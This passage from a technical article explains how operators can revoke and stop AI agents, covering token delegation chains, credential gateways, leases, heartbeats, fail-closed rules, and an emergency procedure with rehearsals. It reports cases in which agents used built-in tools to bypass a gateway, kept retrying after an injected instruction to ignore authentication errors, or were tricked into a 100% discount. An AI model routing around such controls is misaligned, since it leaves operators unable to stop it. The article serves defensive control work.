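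Agents can instead ask a central server for each sub-agent's token. This makes revocation simpler, but every delegation takes longer and depends on that server.

South describes several remedies:

- The Shared Signals Framework, which sends events such as `session-revoked`, can spread news of a revocation in near real time.
- A working group called IPSIE is writing common requirements for business software, including reliable ways to end sessions.
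- OpenID Provider Commands let an identity provider send a connected system a direct order, such as "Unauthorize", for a particular user's account.
- Credentials limited by number of uses restrict what an agent can do if the revocation arrives late.
- De-provisioning permanently removes the agent's identity and permissions from every system. The organisation also transfers or shuts down anything the agent owned.

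The first three make it more likely that a known system will receive the order and act on it. By themselves, they don't reveal a sub-agent that received its token from another sub-agent at a different company. De-provisioning goes further because it covers what the agent leaves behind, possibly including scheduled jobs, but someone still has to know where to look.

Subramanian and Sengupta suggest that each token include a reference to the token it came from. A service would follow these references back to the user and refuse the call if anyone had revoked a token in the chain. Revoking the first token would then disable the whole chain, including sub-agents the operator did not know about. However, each check takes longer as the chain grows.

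In the travel-booking example, the sub-agents can at first only hold seats and rooms, and they get permission to pay once the user approves the whole trip. If the user stops the process before then, the holds may remain until they expire or someone releases them, but they are much easier to undo than paid bookings.

These proposals address different parts of the problem, and none has been shown to work across a real chain of separate companies. So South's description of revocation as "largely unsolved" still seems fair a year later.

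### What revocation cannot undo

Zhou and Zhang point out that the effect of revocation depends on how far an operation has gone. Revocation can prevent future reads of a customer database, but it can't erase earlier copies. An operator can delete those copies or restrict their use if she controls the software. Revocation also can't retrieve records the agent has already emailed to someone else.

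Once an agent has submitted a request, only the service handling it can still stop it. For example, the operator may have a few minutes to cancel a refund with the payment service before it sends the money.

Sometimes the operator can't tell whether an action took place. Suppose the agent orders replacement stock and the connection fails before the supplier replies. Revoking the agent's permission prevents another attempt but doesn't show whether the first order went through. The operator has to ask the supplier or find a confirmation. Until then, she should treat the stock as possibly bought and keep a record of the original request.

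A second attempt can be risky even with a supplier that detects duplicates. These suppliers usually recognise a repeated request by its identifier, but Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan, perhaps splitting one order into two or using a different tool. The supplier could then treat the new requests as separate orders and fill them all.

Reversing an action is separate work that needs its own authority, so Zhu and Wang's "stopped" verdict doesn't mean that anyone has reversed what the agent did before the barriers were in place. To recover a mistaken refund, the shop may have to charge the customer again or ask for the money back. The operator will need a working login to the payment service for this, so she should make sure the emergency stop doesn't disable her access along with the agent's.

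## Arranging access so that one action can end it

Stopping the shop's agent takes so much work because the agent holds seven kinds of credential, each cancelled in a different way. An organisation can avoid most of this work by keeping the credentials for the connected systems in a gateway instead of giving them to the agent. The agent sends every call through the gateway, which uses the credentials only while the agent has permission. The operator can then end the agent's access by withdrawing that permission in one place.

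*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes such a gateway. The agent's software refers to each secret by a name, and the gateway substitutes the real secret only after approving the call. The gateway in *Sovereign Execution Broker* instead obtains a new short-lived credential for each approved change to a cloud system.

### One call before and after revocation

Suppose the shop has moved its refund key to a gateway. At 9:04 the agent decides to refund a customer $30:

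1. The agent's software sends the gateway the order number and the amount, with proof of the agent's identity.
2. The gateway checks the proof.
3. It checks that the agent currently has permission to issue refunds and that $30 is within its limit.
4. It adds the refund key and sends the request to the payment service.
5. The payment service issues the refund.
6. The gateway logs the call and returns the result to the agent, without the key.

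At 9:05 the operator withdraws the agent's permission, and at 9:06 the agent tries another refund. The gateway still recognises the agent, but at step 3 it finds no current permission and refuses the request, so the payment service never receives it.

The refund key stays the same, so any other programs that share it keep working. The payment service doesn't need to support logout messages or security events.

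One drawback is that every request to the payment service now appears to come from the gateway. Surapani and colleagues point out that a check at the service often identifies only the credential's holder. The gateway's log therefore has to record the agent behind each call, or the operator can't trace a bad refund.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* can also stop every agent at once. The system keeps a number and includes its current value in each approval it issues. The gateway refuses any approval with an old number, so raising the number by one cancels all unused approvals. However, agents can apply for new approvals with the new number, so the operator also has to stop the system from granting them.

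### Checks, leases and heartbeats

To find out that permission has ended, the gateway can query the authority, the service that records each agent's permissions, on every call. In *Sovereign Execution Broker*, this query took a median of 2.4 milliseconds. Reusing a stored answer cut the check to 0.03 milliseconds but caused the delay of up to 5.2 seconds mentioned earlier. For a payment or a deletion, saving two milliseconds hardly seems worth that risk. But according to the paper, thousands of gateways checking often would put a heavy load on the central service.

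The gateway's other work adds more delay. The median delay was 28 milliseconds for a change in Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, and 137 milliseconds for a firewall change at AWS. Most of that time was spent checking the system's current state and obtaining a new credential. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds for the gateway's decision alone, while the model calls in the same tests took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds. Few users would notice the delay, but it could matter for software that makes thousands of changes a second.

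#### Short leases

A lease is a permission that ends by itself unless the authority renews it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes tokens that cover one task, last five minutes by default and allow a limited number of renewals. If the authority refuses to renew, the agent loses access within five minutes. To end access sooner, an operator can revoke one token, or all the tokens for an agent, a task or a chain of delegations.

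The start time of a lease matters. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes a design for supercomputers in which each machine regularly sends signed messages and receives leases in return. The machine counts each lease from when it sent the message and subtracts a safety margin.

Suppose a lease lasts 30 seconds with a two-second margin. The machine sends its message at 9:05:00 and receives the lease at 9:05:08. It counts 30 seconds from when it sent the message and subtracts the margin, so the lease ends at 9:05:28. If it counted 30 seconds from the slow reply instead, its access would last until 9:05:38.

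#### Credentials that lapse without a signal

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes a method that works even when nobody can reach the authority. Deochake works at SentinelOne, a security company. The design is for a parent agent that delegates work to sub-agents:

1. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a short message called a heartbeat, which identifies the current ten-second period.
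2. A sub-agent attaches a recent heartbeat to each request and signs the request with its own key.
3. The receiving system checks both signatures and compares the heartbeat's period with its own clock.
4. It refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than three periods old.

To stop all the sub-agents, the operator stops the parent. Their last heartbeat soon becomes too old, without any revocation message reaching them or the connected systems. The longest delay is:

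**maximum heartbeat age + interval between heartbeats + clock error**

The limit is 40 seconds with a maximum age of 30 seconds, a ten-second interval and accurate clocks. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds. If a system's clock ran 30 seconds slow, the limit would rise to 70 seconds.

Deochake also tested five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with settings that gave a 20-second limit. After the parent stopped, the agents made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds, and their tokens still had almost an hour left. In another test, an agent received an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors. It kept trying, but the system refused all ten attempts.

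Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, but that figure compares a 40-second limit with a one-hour token that nobody revokes. Compared with a five-minute token, the improvement is 7.5-fold.

The method can fail if someone steals the parent's signing key, because the thief could keep producing heartbeats until every system stopped trusting that key. Deochake therefore recommends keeping the key in secure hardware. An operator can withhold heartbeats from one sub-agent to stop it, but all of a parent's sub-agents receive the same heartbeats, so the stopped sub-agent could probably use a copy from another.

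Every receiving system must also run the check, and the provider of an outside help desk or payment service may be unwilling to add it. A gateway could run the check instead, using heartbeats from a service the operator controls.

| Method | Longest delay after revocation | If the authority is unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Check on every call | One check, or about five seconds with a five-second stored answer | The gateway has to refuse calls or accept unchecked ones |
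| Five-minute lease | Five minutes | Agents work until their leases end |
| Ten-second heartbeat | 40 seconds, plus clock error | Systems can still check heartbeats, but agents lose access if new ones stop arriving |

### Closing every other route

A single switch can stop an agent only if every route to the connected systems goes through the gateway. Kodathala tested two agent programs that could use a gateway but also had built-in tools for running commands, handling files and using the web. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway.

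Kodathala offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest. A script can scan the agent's configuration for tools that overlap with the gateway's. The organisation can put the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway. It can also keep every secret on the gateway, so a tool that bypasses the gateway has no credential to use.

Connected systems can also refuse calls from anyone but the gateway, as the tool servers in *Mandato* (2026) do. The gateway proves its identity with a certificate. An outside service may not offer this setting. If it accepts the refund key from any computer, the shop has to make sure nobody else has a copy.

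Two of the shop agent's routes would need more work. The agent uses the help desk through an employee's browser, so the shop would have to replace this with calls through the gateway. For the stock database, the gateway must pass on each query itself, because if it only opened a connection for the agent, that connection could stay open after the operator withdrew permission.

#### Copied credentials

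Moving the refund key to the gateway doesn't remove copies from old configuration files or backups, so the shop should change the key during the move and give the new one only to the gateway.

Temporary credentials can leak too. The AWS credentials in *Sovereign Execution Broker* last 15 minutes, the shortest time its AWS method allows, and the Kubernetes ones last 60 seconds. A stolen copy would work until it expired, even if the gateway withdrew permission sooner. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) reduces this risk by tying each token to one program's identity, so a copy is useless to any other program.

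*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a way to protect credentials without a central gateway. The agent has a separate key for each connected system, stored in secure hardware. When the identity provider sends a revocation event, software on that hardware destroys the keys. This would make the keys much harder to copy, but each system has to accept them, and the revocation event still has to reach the hardware.

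#### The gateway as a target

A central gateway gives an attacker one place to find every credential. Kodathala acknowledges that a fully compromised gateway defeats the design. In *CapSeal* (2026), a single component grants access, uses the secrets and revokes access. This makes revocation simpler, but a flaw in that component could expose everything.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) therefore also keeps the connected systems' own permission checks. For example, the shop's payment service could refuse any refund above $200, even if the request came from the gateway.

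### Refusing calls when in doubt

Suppose a network fault cuts the gateway off from the authority at 9:04, and the operator withdraws the agent's permission at 9:05. If the gateway keeps relying on the last answer it received, the agent can keep working until someone repairs the network. An attacker could cause such a fault.

An emergency stop is reliable only if the gateway refuses calls when it can't confirm permission. *Sovereign Execution Broker* does this once its stored permission check is five seconds old. In 1,000 simulated tests of this fault, the gateway let no unauthorised changes through after the check expired. *Bounded Agents* also refuses a call if it can't save a record of it.

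This arrangement also stops healthy agents when the authority is down. If it is down for ten minutes, none of the shop's agents can issue refunds for most of that time. The gateway is also a single point of failure, as *Sovereign Execution Broker* acknowledges. Its prototype ran three copies of the gateway, and the paper recommends spreading copies across separate data centres with a backup database.

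Heartbeats have a similar problem. When Deochake simulated a network that lost 10% of heartbeats, systems wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. A complete loss of heartbeats would freeze every sub-agent within 40 seconds, which Deochake calls unacceptable for critical work. Sending three heartbeats in advance reduced wrongful refusals to 0.01%, but an agent already holding them could keep working up to 30 seconds longer after its parent stopped.

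The shop can choose different rules for different calls. During a fault, it might let agents look up products for another five minutes but immediately refuse refunds and deletions. A wrong lookup usually does little harm, and a person can issue an urgent refund.

Staff need a separate way in for this, often called "break-glass" access. In *Sovereign Execution Broker*, an authorised person signs an emergency request with credentials that agents can't use. Each use of this access triggers an alert and leaves a permanent record.

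### Pausing an agent or cutting it off

Even a correct stop can do harm if it interrupts a business process. The shop's agent might have refunded an order but not yet cancelled the delivery, so the customer would receive both the money and the goods.

*HearthNet* (2026), a system of agents for smart homes, sorts unfinished work when an agent stops responding. It closes confirmed tasks. It reissues a task already under way only if another agent can do it and receives new authorisation. Otherwise, the task waits for another attempt or goes to a person for review. A gateway log would let the shop sort its refunds in much the same way, because it records which requests the gateway sent and which received an answer.

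ServiceNow, which sells software for running business processes, argues that an operator should match the response to the risk. Anthony (2026), in *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*, reported on a broadcast interview with Bhakti Pitre, a vice president at the company, at Okta's September conference. Pitre said of the kill switch, "It's not on and off." An agent that has stopped producing results may only need to be paused and investigated. But if an attacker tricks an agent with a 10% discount limit into offering 100%, Pitre would "pull the plug".

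ServiceNow has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells a product for governing agents and can map each agent to the business processes that depend on it. The argument is still sensible, because an operator who knows what depends on an agent can choose a less damaging way to stop it.

If the shop's agent makes two calls a second, it can make 600 more while people spend five minutes choosing what to stop. The operator should therefore pause every call that can change something, then decide what to restore. A gateway makes this practical because a pause is quick to reverse, whereas a deleted key may take hours to replace everywhere. *Mandato* can also hold an individual call until a person approves or rejects it.

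A gateway could also have refused the 100% discount without interrupting the agent's other work. But such limits can block legitimate work. In a banking test, Kodathala allowed payments only to known recipients. The gateway blocked all seven of the attacker's calls, but also one legitimate payment to a new recipient. With no attack under way, the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 100% to 80%.

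#### Who can use the switch

Anyone who can stop every agent can also disrupt the business, by mistake or on purpose. *Sovereign Execution Broker* doesn't assume that the broker's administrators are trustworthy, since one of them could misuse an emergency override.

A reasonable rule is to let one person on duty pause an agent but require two people to restore its access. A mistaken pause may lose the company some business, but a mistaken restart could let the damage continue. The switch should alert other staff whenever someone uses it. Agents should not be able to operate the switch through the gateway, because a compromised agent could then shut down the others.

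### An emergency procedure

If all of an agent's access goes through the gateway, the operator begins by withdrawing its permission there. She should also block its access to the model if she can. Most organisations will still have some credentials outside the gateway, and she should deal with those in this order:

1. **Block new tokens.** Disable the agent's registration, suspend sign-in for any account it uses, and end that account's session at the identity provider. Otherwise, the agent may be able to replace whatever she cancels next.
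2. **Revoke refresh tokens.** Do this at every issuer, including applications that issue their own. An issuer that missed the first step might still exchange a refresh token for a new access token.
3. **Revoke access tokens.** With no way to get new ones, the agent loses access for good at each system that refuses its current token. Block its cloud roles at this stage too.
4. **End sessions.** Close the agent's sessions in each application. If she did this before the first step, the agent's browser might log straight back in.
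5. **Change static keys.** This comes late because someone has to do it separately at each service, and it may interrupt other programs. A second person can start on it immediately.
6. **Stop running work.** As Zhu and Wang showed, work the agent has already queued can outlast its tokens. Clearing the queues at this point also means the agent can't refill them.
7. **Verify.** Test each system and look for later changes, because a successful reply to any of these orders may not mean that access has ended.

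The order in which the operator cancels credentials matters most when those credentials can replace one another. If the agent is doing damage through one credential, such as the refund key, the operator should cancel it immediately.

#### Why revoking access tokens first can fail

Suppose the shop's calendar checks every token with its issuer, and the agent has an access token that expires at 10:00. The operator starts with that token:

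- At 9:05:00 she revokes the access token.
- At 9:05:01 the calendar refuses the agent's next call.
- At 9:05:02 the agent's software treats the refusal as an expired token, and exchanges its refresh token for a new access token that lasts an hour.
- At 9:05:30 the operator revokes the refresh token.

If the issuer doesn't cancel the new access token at the same time, the agent can read the calendar until 10:05:02. If the operator had skipped her first step and revoked only the refresh token before the agent used it, access would have ended at 10:00, about five minutes earlier.

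The problem could last longer if the exchange also gave the agent a new refresh token. The operator's list would contain only the old token, and revoking that might not revoke the new one.

### Rehearsing the procedure

An operator can rehearse the procedure with a harmless agent that makes one test call a second to each system. Whoever is on duty should run the rehearsal, at night as well as during the day, since the person who wrote the procedure may be asleep when the shop needs it. For each system, she records:

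- when she gave the order
- when the system first refused a call
- when it last accepted one
- when any leftover work last changed something
- when healthy agents could work normally again

The result is the time from the order to the last accepted call, since some servers may refuse the agent before others do.

These pass marks are illustrative:

| Class of system | Pass mark | What to change after a failure |
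|---|---|---|
| Systems behind the gateway | 10 seconds | Shorten the time the gateway stores an answer |
| Systems that check tokens with the issuer | 1 minute | Shorten the time each system stores an answer |
| Applications with their own sessions | 2 minutes | Repair the logout connection, or give staff on duty the right to end sessions |
| Systems that accept self-contained tokens | 5 minutes | Issue shorter tokens, or move the system behind the gateway |
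| Cloud roles | 5 minutes | Prepare the blocking policy in advance |
| Services with static keys | 15 minutes | Move the key behind the gateway |
| Queues and scheduled jobs | No new changes after 15 minutes | Make the worker refuse jobs from a stopped agent |

A system that can do serious damage needs a stricter mark, based on how much harm the business can tolerate:

**pass mark in seconds = harmful calls the business can tolerate ÷ calls per second**

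If the shop could recover from 20 wrongful refunds and its agent can issue two a second, the payment service must block the agent within ten seconds. Changing the refund key by hand in 15 minutes would meet the general target for static keys but allow 1,800 refunds. The refund key should therefore be among the first moved behind the gateway.

A separate rehearsal should cut the gateway off from the authority. The gateway passes if it starts refusing risky calls as soon as its stored answer expires. The operator should also count the healthy agents that stop and check that staff can still issue an urgent refund. If they can't, someone may be tempted to make the gateway accept unchecked calls during the next outage, which could also let a revoked agent through.
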